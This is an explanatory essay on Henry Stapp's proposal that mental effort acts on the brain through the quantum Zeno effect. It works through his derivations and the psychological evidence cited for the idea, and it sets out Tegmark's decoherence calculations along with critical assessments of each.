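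## How does Stapp use the Zeno effect to explain mental effort?

In the beryllium experiment, quantum theory predicted the result for any number of laser pulses, but the physicists chose the number. Stapp argues that a person makes a similar choice about their own brain, and that mental effort makes the questions repeat often enough that the "yes" pattern of brain activity lasts long enough to produce an action.

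### The three processes

The founders of quantum theory, including Niels Bohr and Werner Heisenberg, treated it as a set of rules for predicting what an observer will find. They left the observer and the measuring instruments outside the quantum description. John von Neumann noted that instruments are also made of atoms. He extended the quantum description to the instruments and then to the observer's body and brain, until only the observer's experience remained outside. Stapp recounts in *Quantum Interactive Dualism* (2006) that Eugene Wigner called this the "orthodox interpretation".

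Stapp thinks this arrangement literally describes what happens in the brain. In his view, each conscious experience goes with a collapse of the person's brain state, which removes the patterns of activity that do not fit the experience. The mathematics does not require this interpretation, and physicists who give consciousness no role use the same equations. Stapp divides the changes in a brain state into three processes.

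| Process | What happens | What determines it, according to Stapp |
|---|---|---|
| Process 1 | The mind puts a yes-or-no question to the brain, which separates the "yes" part of its state from the "no" part | No known law, not even a statistical one |
| Process 2 | The state changes undisturbed | The Schrödinger equation |
| Process 3 | One answer occurs, and the other part of the state disappears | Chance, with probabilities from the Born rule |

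If S is the density matrix and P is the projection for "yes", Process 1 replaces S with

PSP + (1 − P)S(1 − P)

In the two-well example, asking whether the electron is on the right leaves the probabilities at 0.64 and 0.36 but removes the two coherences of 0.48.

The philosopher John Searle objected that quantum indeterminism is pure randomness, which is not enough for free will. Stapp (2008), in *Philosophy of Mind and the Problem of Free Will*, replies that randomness enters only in the answer to a question, such as the result of a measurement. A physicist decides for reasons whether to measure a particle's position or its momentum, and quantum theory assigns no probability to that decision. Stapp likewise locates the mind's freedom in the choice of which question to pose and when, which leaves the Born rule intact. But a choice that quantum theory leaves open may still have an ordinary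 physical cause, and what makes the choice is a separate dispute.

Choosing questions also seems to give the mind very little power. In *A Debate with Henry Stapp*, his critic says that causal influence "would be empty without influence on outcomes". Stapp acknowledges in his 2006 paper that random answers tend to wash out the effect of choosing the questions. His solution is the Zeno effect, in which repeating a question promptly after a "yes" makes another "yes" very likely.

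### Calcium ions and the mixture of brain states

The mind can choose among possibilities only if the brain's state contains more than one. To show that it does, Stapp (2000) quantifies his argument about calcium ions in *The importance of quantum decoherence in brain processes*. He grants for the sake of argument that everything else in the brain behaves classically.

In a channel about one nanometre wide, an ion's sideways velocity is uncertain by at least ħ/2mΔx, where m is the ion's mass and Δx is the channel's width. For calcium this is about 0.8 metres per second. The ion's typical thermal speed in any one direction is about 250 metres per second, roughly 300 times greater, which matches Stapp's figure. An ion flying straight to the trigger site, about 50 nanometres away, would arrive in 0.2 nanoseconds with its position uncertain by about 0.16 nanometres, close to the ion's width.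 Stapp concludes that this spread is enough for the terminal's state to include both release and non-release.

The result depends on the width of the channel. The Panda's Thumb's *Dembski, Decoherence and the brain* (2005), a critical blog post, accepts a range of 0.086 to 0.158 nanometres. A calcium ion is wider than this, at about 0.2 nanometres, so the range can only describe how far the ion can move sideways inside the pore. A width of 0.1 nanometres would make the spread at the trigger site ten times larger, about 1.6 nanometres.

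A bigger problem is that the ion collides with water molecules after travelling less than the width of an atom, so it wanders instead of flying straight and takes roughly a microsecond to move 50 nanometres. By then, heat alone has made its position uncertain by tens of nanometres, hundreds of times more than the quantum spread Stapp calculates, so heat accounts for most of the practical uncertainty about whether the ion hits the trigger. Stapp's conclusion may still be correct, because collisions amplify small quantum differences, as Burns calculated for air. After enough collisions, the quantum state would include many different paths for the ion.

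The same split into release and non-release occurs at every active terminal. Two terminals give four combinations, and 1,000 terminals give about 10³⁰¹, without counting small differences in timing. Decoherence quickly turns the superposition into a mixture of nearly classical brain states, and Stapp holds that all of them exist in parallel until a collapse.

Stapp accepts that measurements could not distinguish this mixture from ordinary ignorance about a single state. He thinks the difference matters only in von Neumann and Wigner's framework, where an experience removes real alternatives rather than just revealing which one was there all along. Stapp therefore uses calcium only to produce the alternatives, which is a smaller role than tunneling has in Beck and Eccles's theory. In his theory, the mind acts on a large part of the brain at once rather than on individual vesicles.

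### From intention to action

Stapp calls a pattern of brain activity that tends to cause an action, if it lasts long enough, a template for action. A template has to involve a sizeable part of the brain, because projecting a state onto a single point would add infinite energy to it (Stapp, 2000, *Decoherence, Quantum Zeno Effect, and the Efficacy of Mental Effort*).

Suppose that a woman at a table is about to reach for a cup. Process 2 has left her brain in a mixture of three templates, with these probabilities:

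| Template | Probability at first | Probability after a "no" to reaching |
|---|---|---|
| Reach for the cup | 0.5 | 0 |
| Scratch her nose | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Sit still | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The physical state of her brain determines which question is available. Under Stapp's rule, it is the question most likely to get a "yes", which here is whether the template for reaching is present. Her mind can either consent to posing this question at that moment or not. In the October 2000 paper, Stapp declines to speculate about how the mind decides.

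If she consents, the answer is "yes" with a probability of 0.5. If it is "yes", the other two templates disappear and she experiences an intention to reach. Process 2 then starts to draw her brain away from the remaining template, perhaps because someone speaks to her. If she makes an effort, the questions come faster and each "yes" restores the template, so it lasts until her arm moves.

If the answer is "no", the template for reaching disappears, and the next available question is about scratching her nose. Effort can prolong a "yes" but cannot produce the first one, which depends on the probabilities that her brain has already built up. Repeating the original question would hold the "no" in place, since the Zeno effect preserves either answer.

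The rule for selecting the question works only if the brain has a limited list of suitable questions. A broad question is always at least as likely to get a "yes" as a narrower one that it includes. Without such a list, the rule would therefore select "Is some arm movement under way?" over "Is the right hand reaching for the cup?", and the broadest question of all over every other. Stapp assumes that the brain has this list and says that evolution and trial and error match each question to the right experience.

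Stapp argues that such learning is possible only if conscious effort has physical effects, because otherwise an intention could become attached to the wrong action without consequences. A materialist can agree that effort has effects, because they can take effort to be brain activity.

Stapp also assumes that effort affects the rate of questioning. Von Neumann's theory does not specify the rate, and Stapp adds a "postulate" that effort can raise it. In the March 2000 paper, consent and effort are the only variables under mental control, and by 2008 he describes the timing of the questions as the mind's only influence. He finds a similar idea in the psychologist William James, who thought that the will works by holding an idea before the mind, and he has also cited clinical studies of attention in support.

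### The derivation from 2000

Stapp's two papers from 2000 derive the holding effect in a few lines. Let d be the interval between questions and H the Hamiltonian, which represents the system's energy and governs its undisturbed change, in units where ħ equals 1. Just after a "yes", the state S lies entirely in the "yes" part, so multiplying it by (1 − P) on either side gives zero:

(1 − P)S = S(1 − P) = 0

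During the interval, Process 2 changes the state to

exp(−iHd) S exp(+iHd) ≈ S − id(HS − SH) + terms in d²

The next question separates out the "no" part, which means putting (1 − P) on both sides:

(1 − P)S(1 − P) − id[(1 − P)HS(1 − P) − (1 − P)SH(1 − P)] + terms in d²

Each of the first three terms has S directly beside a (1 − P), so each is zero. This removes the terms linear in d and leaves only d²(1 − P)HSH(1 − P) at this order. The chance of a "no" is therefore cd², where c depends on how strongly H connects the "yes" states to the "no" states. A period T contains T/d questions, so the total chance of a "no" is about cTd, which shrinks in proportion to the interval d.

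The October paper states that the terms linear in d drop out, but this is true only of those that carry the system between "yes" and "no". Putting P on both sides instead leaves −id(PHPS − SPHP), which is generally not zero and describes change within the "yes" part. Stapp is more precise in the March paper, where he writes that rapid questioning effectively replaces H with PHP, which blocks leakage but lets the state change normally as long as the answer would still be "yes". Rapid questioning therefore holds a pattern firmly only when the question is narrow, since a broad one still allows a great deal of change.

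Stapp also writes that the effect can withstand "very strong physical forces". The algebra supports this only if the questions come fast enough. Doubling the strength of a disturbance quadruples c, so the mind must ask four times as often to get the same result. Neither paper from 2000 calculates the interval that a real brain would need. Both note that the algebra is the same for a mixture as for a superposition, which is the basis of Stapp's disputed claim that decoherence does not weaken the effect.

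### Two coupled oscillators

Stapp (2008), in *A Model of the Quantum-Classical and Mind-Brain Connections*, applies the idea to a system that can be solved exactly. Experiments have linked conscious intentions to synchronized electrical rhythms of about 40 hertz in separate parts of the brain. Stapp represents one such rhythm as an oscillator, like a swinging pendulum. He weakly couples it to a second oscillator of the same frequency, which represents its surroundings. The mind can put its questions only to the brain oscillator.

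Without questions, the energy E passes from one oscillator to the other:

energy of the brain oscillator = E cos²(et)

energy of the surroundings oscillator = E sin²(et)

Here e is the coupling strength, and t is measured in units of about 4 milliseconds, the time a 40-hertz oscillator takes to complete one radian of its cycle. The transfer is complete when t = π/(2e). Stapp does not fix e, but if e = 0.01, the transfer takes 0.625 seconds, or 25 cycles.

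On a graph of position against momentum, each oscillator moves in a circle. A classical oscillator is a point on the circle, but Stapp uses a coherent state, a quantum packet about one unit wide whose centre follows the classical path. In the oscillator paper, he puts the radius of the circle, C, at about 10⁶ units for an oscillator with thermal energy at body temperature. Among his other papers from this period, the one on free will gives 10⁷ and *Physicalism Versus Quantum Mechanics* gives 10¹⁵. Calculating C from the thermal energy gives about 6 × 10⁵, so the oscillator paper's value is the right one.

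Stapp's question is whether the brain oscillator is somewhere inside a square 10,000 units wide, because a question about a single packet would require what he calls "fantastic precision". The square moves around the circle the oscillator would follow if nothing drained its energy, so a series of "yes" answers means the rhythm is keeping to its expected course.

After a "yes", the drain pulls the brain oscillator inward by C(et)²/2, which carries a fraction 50(et)² of the state out of the square. If each "yes" restarts this slow beginning, N questions in a time T reduce the total chance of a "no" to about

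50(eT)²/N

With e = 0.01, keeping that chance to about 10 percent for the full 0.625 seconds requires about 1,200 questions, or one every half millisecond. Stapp concludes that rapid questioning makes the brain oscillator follow its expected course.

### A small packet in a large square

But the packet is tiny compared with the square. A packet that starts at the centre takes about 40 milliseconds to drift the 5,000 units to the edge. Until then, the answer is certain to be "yes" and the projection leaves the packet unchanged, because no part of it lies outside the square. Asking the question eighty times in those 40 milliseconds would therefore not slow the packet.

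The packet is drifting at about 250 units per millisecond when it reaches the edge, so it moves its own width in 4 microseconds. With one question every half a millisecond, it moves about 125 units between questions. It will nearly always be entirely inside the square at one question and entirely outside at the next. A question can affect the crossing only if it comes while the packet straddles the edge, so the interval between questions must be well below 4 microseconds, more than a hundred times shorter than the interval from Stapp's formula.

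Stapp's formula assumes a state spread evenly over the square. But this state is equivalent to a mixture of packets that all drift out in the same way. Those nearest the inner edge leave first, and the last leave after about 56 milliseconds.

The formula also requires the slow beginning to restart after every "yes", which does not happen in this model. A stone dropped from rest also starts slowly, falling a distance proportional to the square of the time, because it has not yet picked up speed. Photographing it repeatedly does not reset that speed. In Stapp's model, the motion of the surroundings oscillator plays the role of the stone's speed. It starts at zero, grows as energy arrives, and pulls the brain oscillator inward ever faster. The questions concern only the brain oscillator, so they leave the surroundings oscillator moving. Even if every "yes" put the brain oscillator back at the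 centre of the square, its displacements over N intervals would add up to C(eT)²/2 for any N, so asking more often would not reduce the total.

The precise question that Stapp set aside, whether the brain oscillator is in one particular packet, does produce a Zeno effect. When the displacement is much less than one unit, the chance of a "no" is small and falls with the square of the displacement, so asking more often helps hold the packet in place. With e = 0.01 and a radius of 10⁶, a 90 percent chance of holding the packet for 0.625 seconds requires one question about every 60 femtoseconds.

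Even this would not stop energy from flowing into the surroundings. The brain oscillator, held at full strength, would keep driving the surroundings oscillator, which would end up with about two and a half times the brain oscillator's energy. Whatever carries out the measurements would have to supply that energy.

Using more of the brain raises the required rate further. In the free-will paper, Stapp describes a template as a synchronised oscillation in many regions, and the answer is "yes" only if all of them are in the expected state. If each of 1,000 regions independently has a 0.01 percent chance of failing during an action, the chance that at least one fails is about 10 percent. To keep that overall chance constant, the frequency of questions must rise in proportion to the number of regions.

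### One question per millisecond

In *Mind, Brain, and Neuroscience*, Stapp (2014) derives a much lower rate from brain recordings. He considers a column of cortex 2.4 millimetres long and 0.05 millimetres wide on each side, with a magnetic field of half a picotesla oscillating at 20 hertz. The field's energy is about 10⁻³⁰ joules, or roughly 80 quanta. Measured in quanta, the energy equals the square of the orbit's radius R, so R is about 9. Stapp concludes that the process operates at the quantum scale, where a small change in R changes the energy significantly.

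Here the questions do more than hold the oscillation in place. Each one asks whether the radius is slightly larger than before, by an amount Δ, so that a run of "yes" answers makes the oscillation grow. This is von Neumann's version of the effect. For small Δ, the chance of a "yes" is 1 − Δ². To have a 90 percent chance that all N answers are "yes", NΔ² must be about 0.1. The total change ΔR equals NΔ, which gives

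N = 10(ΔR)²

Raising R from 9 to 10 in steps of 0.1 therefore takes ten questions and increases the energy by 23 percent. Stapp takes the time available from recordings of the motor cortex of monkeys making instructed movements, in which the 20-hertz activity changed significantly within 10 milliseconds. Ten questions in 10 milliseconds is one per millisecond, which he describes as a normal time scale for neuroscience.

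The recordings show only that the activity changed over that time. They do not measure the questions, and Stapp assumes that the Zeno effect governed the movements and that R changed by one unit. Because N grows with the square of the change in R, a change of three units would take 90 questions, about one every tenth of a millisecond.

The low rate also depends on the very small energy used in the calculation. Half a picotesla is within the range that sensors record outside the head, and the calculation counts only the field's energy, not that of the charges and currents that produce it. The result is more than three billion times smaller than k_BT, the average energy of an oscillation in equilibrium with warm tissue. A 20-hertz oscillation with energy k_BT would have a radius of about 570,000 instead of 9. Raising that radius by the same proportion, one ninth, in 10 milliseconds would take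 about 40 billion questions, or one every quarter of a picosecond. In the 2008 oscillator paper, Stapp assumed that an active brain state has even more energy than k_BT, and wrote that a higher energy "makes our approximation even better". A higher energy does make the oscillation more nearly classical, but it also requires much faster questioning.

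## What psychological and clinical evidence has been offered for Stapp's model?

In Stapp's model, mental effort controls only the rate at which questions to the brain are repeated. In *Quantum physics in neuroscience and psychology* (2005), Stapp, the psychiatrist Jeffrey Schwartz and the neuroscientist Mario Beauregard call this rate "attention density" and argue that it explains findings from psychotherapy, brain imaging and experiments on attention. In their model, a brain without effort behaves roughly as classical statistical physics predicts, and effort can cause "important departures" from those predictions. Testing this would require calculating how long a pattern of brain activity should last on ordinary assumptions and then showing that effort makes it last longer, which none of the studies they cite did.

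### Therapy for obsessions and phobias

People with obsessive-compulsive disorder have intrusive thoughts and feel driven to repeat acts such as washing or checking. In Schwartz's therapy, they learn to treat the thoughts as symptoms and turn their attention elsewhere, which takes effort. In 1996, Schwartz's team reported scans of nine patients before and after about ten weeks of treatment, and combined the results with those of nine patients from an earlier study. The scans measured how much glucose each part of the brain used. Glucose use in the caudate nucleus, a structure deep in the brain that helps select actions, fell more in patients who responded well to treatment than in those who responded poorly.

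Beauregard's team scanned twelve women with spider phobia while they watched films of spiders. Before therapy, the films activated part of the right prefrontal cortex and the parahippocampal gyrus, a region involved in memory. After successful therapy, the films no longer activated either region.

On Stapp's account, effort holds the healthier response in place long enough to guide behaviour, and repetition then changes the brain. The ordinary account is that the effort is itself brain activity and that practice changes the connections between neurons. On both accounts, brain scans taken after successful therapy should differ from those taken before it. Each glucose scan also averaged activity over roughly half an hour, so it could not show whether effort had held a pattern of brain activity in place for an extra second.

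In the earlier study, glucose use in the caudate fell in patients who improved with either therapy or the drug fluoxetine, so effortful attention is not the only way to produce this change. Stapp could reply that the drug produces it by a different route, but the comparison gives no reason to think that the therapy's route is a quantum one.

Schwartz and colleagues also argue on practical grounds that patients have to believe their effort works to sustain it, so a therapist who regards effort as an illusion may undermine the treatment. This may be good clinical advice, but materialists who take effort to be brain activity can give it too.

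### Rethinking an upsetting picture

In 2002, the psychologist Kevin Ochsner and his colleagues showed disturbing photographs to fifteen women in a scanner that tracks blood oxygen. The women attended to their feelings on some trials and on others reinterpreted the picture so that it no longer upset them. Reinterpreting increased activity in the prefrontal cortex and reduced it in the amygdala, which responds to threats, and in part of the orbitofrontal cortex.

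Schwartz and colleagues say the effort to reinterpret holds a "reappraise" template in place through the Zeno effect, and this template suppresses the emotional response. A conventional neuroscientist would say that prefrontal neurons keep the instruction active by exciting one another, and that their connections to other regions reduce the response. The accounts differ only over what sustains the prefrontal activity. The scans could not show which is right, because blood oxygen changes over seconds and reflects the combined activity of very many neurons.

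The 2005 paper relies here on a philosophical objection about how classical particles could give rise to understanding an instruction or to a feeling of effort. The question is a serious one for materialists, but Ochsner's data do not bear on it. Stapp's equations do not answer it either, because they take the experience of effort as given and describe only its effects.

### Doing two things at once

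The paper's largest body of evidence comes from *The Psychology of Attention* (1998), a review by the psychologist Harold Pashler. People can take in several sights and sounds at once, but they select responses one at a time. If two signals arrive close together and each requires a choice, the second response is delayed, as if it had to wait for the first. Pashler called this limit a central bottleneck and found its cause "quite puzzling".

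Schwartz and colleagues identify the bottleneck with the single sequence of questions in Stapp's theory. They correctly add that classical physics does not require a bottleneck, since two responses could take separate routes through the brain. But a classical system can also have one. A computer with a single processor does, and so would a brain in which both choices need the same group of neurons.

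A single sequence of questions also would not by itself make one task wait for the other. The delays in these experiments last up to a few tenths of a second. Even at Stapp's lowest proposed rate, one question per millisecond, the mind could switch between the two tasks a hundred times in a tenth of a second. The 2005 paper adds a limit on how many effortful questions a person can produce per second. The theory does not predict that number, and sharing it between two tasks would more naturally weaken both than make one wait.

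Several of Pashler's other findings fit the idea of a limited resource:

- Mental exertion reduces the force that a person can apply with their muscles.
- In one experiment, people took an intelligence test while responding to rapid tones with a foot, and their measured mental age fell from adult to eight years.
- A second task interferes with retrieving long-term memories but much less with holding items in short-term memory.
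- The bottleneck persists in patients whose cerebral hemispheres surgeons have disconnected.

Schwartz and colleagues attribute the last finding to a projection acting on a large part of the brain at once. But these patients' hemispheres still share structures lower in the brain, which could also create a bottleneck. For muscle force, Schwartz and colleagues say the Zeno effect opposes the brain's physical tendencies roughly in proportion to the capacity devoted to the task, but the Zeno formula does not give that relation. When losses are small, halving the number of questions doubles the chance of losing the template. A rise from 1 to 2 percent would have little effect on force, while a rise from 10 to 20 percent would have a larger one. Without a measured rate, the model does not predict how much force a person should lose.

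It is also hard to see which result would have counted against the model. Pashler reports that a faster pace often makes a task feel more effortful without changing performance, while larger incentives often increase both effort and performance. The paper counts both findings as support. Each interpretation is reasonable by itself, since a faster task may need more effort to maintain the same performance, but a model that does not quantify effort can fit either result. In his 2006 paper, Stapp concedes that materialist accounts of these data "may be achievable", though he considers them less well founded in physics.

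### A quantum model of binocular rivalry

The evidence from binocular rivalry includes a quantitative fit, which the other studies lack. If one eye sees a house and the other a face, people usually see the house for a few seconds and then the face, alternating at irregular intervals, rather than a blend of the two. Psychologists record how long each image dominates.

Manousakis (2007), in *Quantum formalism to describe binocular rivalry*, treats the two percepts like the two wells in the electron example. Just after a person sees image 1, the state is entirely "image 1". If no observation follows for a time t, the chance of still finding image 1 is

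cos²(2πt/T)

where T is the period of the undisturbed oscillation. Observations come in bursts, which Manousakis links to bursts of firing in neurons. During a burst, rapid observations keep returning the state to the image already seen. Between bursts, the state drifts towards the other image. A computer draws the times of the observations at random and builds up a distribution of dominance durations.

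The model has three main adjustable quantities, and Manousakis chose different values for each set of data.

| Data | Period T | Gap between bursts | Length of burst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lehky (1995) | 6.2 s | 0.9 s | 0.28 s |
| Levelt (1968), in units of the mean duration | 3 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| One person who had taken LSD | 2.0 s | 0.25 s | 1 s |

The curves match the data well, and Manousakis notes that the burst timings resemble recordings from alert cats. In *The Quantum-Classical and Mind-Brain Linkages* (2007), Stapp calls this success "the first quantitative indication" that von Neumann's theory of observation works at this level of brain activity.

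The Zeno effect plays a modest role in the fitted model. In the fit to Lehky's data, the chance of a switch is about 0.3 percent during a burst of 28 observations 10 milliseconds apart, and about 63 percent during a gap of 0.9 seconds. Almost every switch therefore happens when nobody is observing. Doubling the rate of observation within bursts would cut the 0.3 percent to about 0.15 percent and leave the durations almost unchanged, as Manousakis also found. To change the durations much, effort would have to shorten the gaps.

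Manousakis claims less for his model than Stapp does. It describes what people report seeing and is not meant to describe the dynamics of the brain. Its equation of motion does not contain Planck's constant, which sets the scale of quantum effects in physics, even though Stapp prefers the model to a rival partly because the rival leaves the constant out.

Stapp tries to supply the missing physics with two coupled oscillators, one for each image. The oscillator must still be in its expected wave packet from one question to the next, a few milliseconds later, so the coupling has to be very weak. With the 40-hertz frequency and thermal energy of his 2008 model, energy would take more than an hour and a half to pass from one oscillator to the other. In Manousakis's fit to Lehky's data, an unobserved percept changes completely in 1.55 seconds, about 4,000 times faster. The oscillators therefore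 do not provide a physical basis for the fitted curve.

### Neural models of the same alternation

In the usual neural explanation, a separate group of neurons represents each image, and the groups inhibit each other. The dominant group gradually fatigues, its inhibition weakens, and the other group becomes dominant. Random variation in firing makes the intervals irregular. Laing and Chow built such a model from individual spiking neurons in 2002, and Moreno-Bote, Rinzel and Rubin (2007) modelled alternations that noise itself triggers. *Binocular rivalry reveals an out-of-equilibrium neural dynamics suited for decision-making* relates such switching to how the brain interprets ambiguous scenes. Manousakis accepts that successful classical models exist and offers the quantum formalism as a possible complement.

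The neural account better explains a finding from Levelt. Strengthening the image in one eye, for example by raising its contrast, shortens the periods when the other eye's image dominates. In a neural model, this happens because the group of neurons for the stronger image recovers sooner from suppression. Manousakis proposes that the contrast makes a person observe one of the percepts more often while experiencing it. But in the quantum model, more frequent observation makes a percept last longer, so the other image's periods would shorten only if observations became less frequent during them.

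### The Necker-Zeno model

A Necker cube is a line drawing of a cube that seems to face first one way and then the other. In *Quantum Zeno Features of Bistable Perception*, Atmanspacher, Filk and Römer apply the mathematics of the Zeno effect to these reversals without claiming that neurons are in quantum states. They attribute the quantum-like behaviour to reducing an extremely complicated system to two states.

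Their model relates three times. The brain updates its view of the cube every ΔT. Without updates, the view would change over a time t₀. With them, it lasts for an average time ⟨T⟩, called the dwell time. The Zeno formula gives

⟨T⟩ × ΔT ≈ t₀²

The calculation uses 30 milliseconds for ΔT, about the shortest interval at which people can tell which of two events came first, and about 3 seconds for the typical dwell time. The formula then gives a t₀ of about 300 milliseconds, roughly how long a stimulus takes to reach awareness. The agreement is interesting but loose, because each figure is only an order-of-magnitude estimate and psychologists have measured many other intervals that could have been used instead.

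Atmanspacher, Bach and colleagues (2008), in *Cognitive Time Scales in a Necker-Zeno Model for Bistable Perception*, describe stricter tests that use a flashing image. In the first, ten people watched a lattice of Necker cubes that repeatedly disappeared for between 50 milliseconds and a second. The model treats the length of the blank as t₀ when it exceeds about 300 milliseconds, so the dwell time should grow with the square of that length. It did, and a quadratic curve fitted better than a linear or cubic one. The best value of ΔT was 70 milliseconds, not 30.

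A second experiment, with twelve people, used shorter blanks. The best fit gave a ΔT of 16 milliseconds, but the paper lists fifteen settings that fit almost equally well, with ΔT anywhere from 14.5 to 59.5 milliseconds. The team had added a start-up period because the original model predicted the wrong distribution of dwell times, and this addition made the model more flexible.

### Why the fits do not identify a mechanism

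The two Zeno models make different predictions about flashing images, so using Zeno mathematics does not commit a model to one prediction. In Manousakis's model, the state freezes during a blank, so the average duration of a percept grows linearly with the length of the blank. In the Necker-Zeno model, it grows with the square of that length. Both papers cite the same 1966 experiment by Orbach and colleagues as support. Manousakis's model also predicts that longer exposures between blanks shorten the average duration. With blanks of 0.7 seconds, lengthening each exposure from 0.05 to 0.4 seconds should cut it more than fivefold, but exposure length made little difference in the experiment with ten people. That experiment used Necker cubes instead of binocular rivalry, so the comparison is not conclusive.

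Classical processes can also produce the same curves. Suppose that a group of neurons becomes steadily more likely to switch the longer it goes without a refreshing signal, and that each signal resets it. If the chance of switching per second is 2g²s, where s is the time since the last signal and g is a constant, the chance of lasting through an interval ΔT is

exp(−g²ΔT²)

Over a longer time t, which contains t/ΔT such intervals, the chance that the percept lasts is exp(−g²ΔT × t), the same formula the Necker-Zeno model gives for frequent updates. More frequent signals therefore make the percept last longer, even though the process involves only fatigue and recovery. The typical shape of the dwell-time distribution doesn't favor the Necker-Zeno model either, because it resembles a gamma distribution, which can also describe, for example, the time taken by three random events in a row.

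In *Non-classical correlations in bistable perception?*, Filk proposes a stricter test based on temporal Bell inequalities. These limit how strongly answers given at different times can be correlated if the system always has a definite state and measuring it does not disturb it. The Necker-Zeno model predicts that perception will violate these limits. But asking people what they see may change what they see next, so a violation could have an ordinary explanation. Even if no such explanation applied, a violation would support using quantum-like mathematics to describe perception but would not show that there is a quantum state in the brain.

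### Does effort speed up the updates?

If effort makes the questions come faster, trying to hold one view of the cube should shorten ΔT. In *EEG correlates of cognitive time scales in the Necker-Zeno model*, Kornmeier, Friedel and colleagues (2017) asked experienced meditators and others either to watch passively or to hold their current view. They used the timing of an electrical brain response as a measure of t₀. Dwell times and the timing of the response differed between the conditions, but ΔT stayed constant.

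Stapp's theory would lead us to expect the opposite if ΔT is the interval between his questions. He could reply that his questions are separate from the model's updates and come much faster, but then the Necker-Zeno results, including the successful fits, would not be evidence about his questions.

Other findings on attention are mixed. Manousakis cites a 2005 experiment in which attention prolonged dominance in binocular rivalry, as Stapp would expect. The 2008 paper cites studies of ambiguous figures in which distraction lengthened dwell times and vigilance shortened them. It also reports that people have much less voluntary control over binocular rivalry than over figures like the Necker cube, which makes rivalry a poor choice for demonstrating the power of effort.

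### An observation that would favour Stapp

A convincing test would measure the rate of questions independently of how long the brain pattern lasts. It would be circular to infer a high rate from a long-lasting pattern and then use that rate to explain why the pattern lasted. Experimenters would also have to record the neural signals that normally sustain the pattern and show that these signals cannot account for the extra time.

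The prediction should also involve Planck's constant, since a classical resetting process can reproduce the rest. For a question about a particular quantum state, the Zeno formula gives the total chance of a "no" from the state's energy spread ΔE, the number of questions n, the length of the period and ħ. If experimenters could measure ΔE and n, they could calculate how long the pattern should last without fitting any parameters to the data. A match across several levels of effort would be strong evidence for Stapp's model, because a process of fatigue and recovery would not be expected to follow a formula containing ħ.

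To hold a pattern for one second with a 90 percent chance of success, at one question per millisecond, the energy spread ΔE must be no more than about 10⁻³³ joules, which is about four trillion times smaller than the thermal energy k_BT at body temperature. The number of questions needed per second rises as the square of ΔE.

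## How fast do brain states lose quantum coherence?

In *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2000) calculated how quickly water and ions would destroy a quantum superposition in the brain. For a neuron in a superposition of firing and resting, he found a decoherence time of 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁹ seconds. A neuron takes 0.1 to 1 millisecond to fire, at least 10¹⁵ times longer. Stapp, whose reply has the same title, quotes Tegmark's result as 10⁻²³ seconds, but the shortest time in Tegmark's paper is 10⁻²⁰ seconds.

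### A neuron both firing and resting

When a neuron fires, sodium ions rush in through its membrane and change the voltage across it. In a superposition of firing and resting, the same ions are both inside and outside the cell. Tegmark estimated their number from the charge needed to change the voltage:

N = π d L f ε₀ (U₁ − U₀) / (q h)

Here d and L are the diameter and length of the nerve fibre, f is the uninsulated fraction of its surface, U₁ − U₀ is the change in voltage, h is the thickness of the membrane, q is the charge on one ion, and ε₀ is the permittivity of empty space. Tegmark took a fibre 10 centimetres long and 10 micrometres wide, with a thousandth of its surface uninsulated, a voltage change of 0.1 volts and a membrane 8 nanometres thick. These values give about two million ions, which he rounds to one million, each displaced by about 10 nanometres. The formula treats the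 membrane as empty space. A real membrane stores roughly nine times as much charge per volt, so the true number of ions is higher and coherence would disappear even faster.

Tegmark considered three ways in which the surroundings could record which side an ion is on: collisions with other ions, collisions with water molecules, and the electrical pull of ions further away. For collisions, the coherence of a single ion shrinks after a time t by the factor

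exp(−Λt [1 − exp(−Δx²/2λ²)])

Λ is the number of collisions per second, Δx is the distance between the ion's two positions, and λ is the quantum wavelength of the particle that hits it. At body temperature, λ is about 0.03 nanometres for a water molecule. Since 10 nanometres is more than 300 times larger, the inner exponential is practically zero, and a single collision is enough to reveal which side the ion is on. With N ions in superposition, a collision with any one of them will do, so the decoherence time is

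τ = 1/(N n σ v)

For collisions with water, the numbers are as follows.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| n | water molecules per cubic nanometre | 33 |
| σ | target area for a collision that strongly deflects the molecule | 2.1 square nanometres |
| v | typical speed | 330 metres per second |
| nσv | collisions per second for one ion | 2.3 × 10¹³ |
| N | ions in superposition | 10⁶ |
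| τ | decoherence time | 4 × 10⁻²⁰ seconds |

One ion would keep its coherence for about 43 femtoseconds, and a million ions together would keep it for a millionth of that time. Tegmark rounds the density of water up and gets about 10⁻²⁰ seconds for the million ions. Collisions with other ions give a similar figure, and the pull of more distant ions gives 10⁻¹⁹ seconds.

These times are too short to take literally. Light travels only about 3 picometres in 10⁻²⁰ seconds, much less than the width of an atom, and a molecular collision takes far longer than that. The formula assumes that the surroundings have no memory, so that the force at one moment is unrelated to the force at the next. Dewan (2026), in *Finite-Memory Extension of Tegmark's Decoherence Bound in Biological Media*, drops this assumption and obtains

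τ = √(τ_T × τ_c)

where τ_T is Tegmark's time and τ_c is how long the forces stay correlated. Dewan puts τ_c at 10⁻¹⁴ to 10⁻¹³ seconds for the fluid in a neuron and considers the result effectively the same as Tegmark's. In fact, the formula then gives 1 to 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ seconds, at least a thousand times longer than 10⁻²⁰. The neuron's superposition would still disappear trillions of times faster than the neuron could fire.

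Tegmark concludes that such a superposition would decohere while it was still forming. He argues that anyone simulating a brain can therefore ignore quantum coherence and use a random number generator for any remaining quantum randomness. A dualist needs that randomness, and decoherence does not remove it. Stapp accepts that brain states decohere this quickly but argues that the Zeno effect survives decoherence.

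### How the time depends on the superposition

Tegmark also calculated how quickly coherence would be lost in microtubules, the protein tubes that help cells keep their shape. The physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff had proposed that microtubules perform quantum computations that underlie consciousness. Tegmark considered a disturbance carrying about a thousand units of charge, in two places at once more than 24 nanometres apart along the tube, and found that it would lose coherence in about 10⁻¹³ seconds.

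In *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński (2002) agree that neurons are unlikely to be in superpositions of firing and resting, but argue that Tegmark's microtubule calculation describes the wrong superposition. In the Penrose–Hameroff theory, the atomic nuclei in each tubulin, the protein that makes up the tube, are displaced by only about their own width, some ten million times less than Tegmark's 24 nanometres. Hagan and colleagues also replaced his net charge with separated positive and negative charges, whose effects partly cancel, and assumed that the surrounding medium weakens electrical forces tenfold. They calculated a decoherence time of 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds, which would rise to between 10 and 100 milliseconds if a gel around a bundle of microtubules also kept disturbances hundreds of nanometres away.

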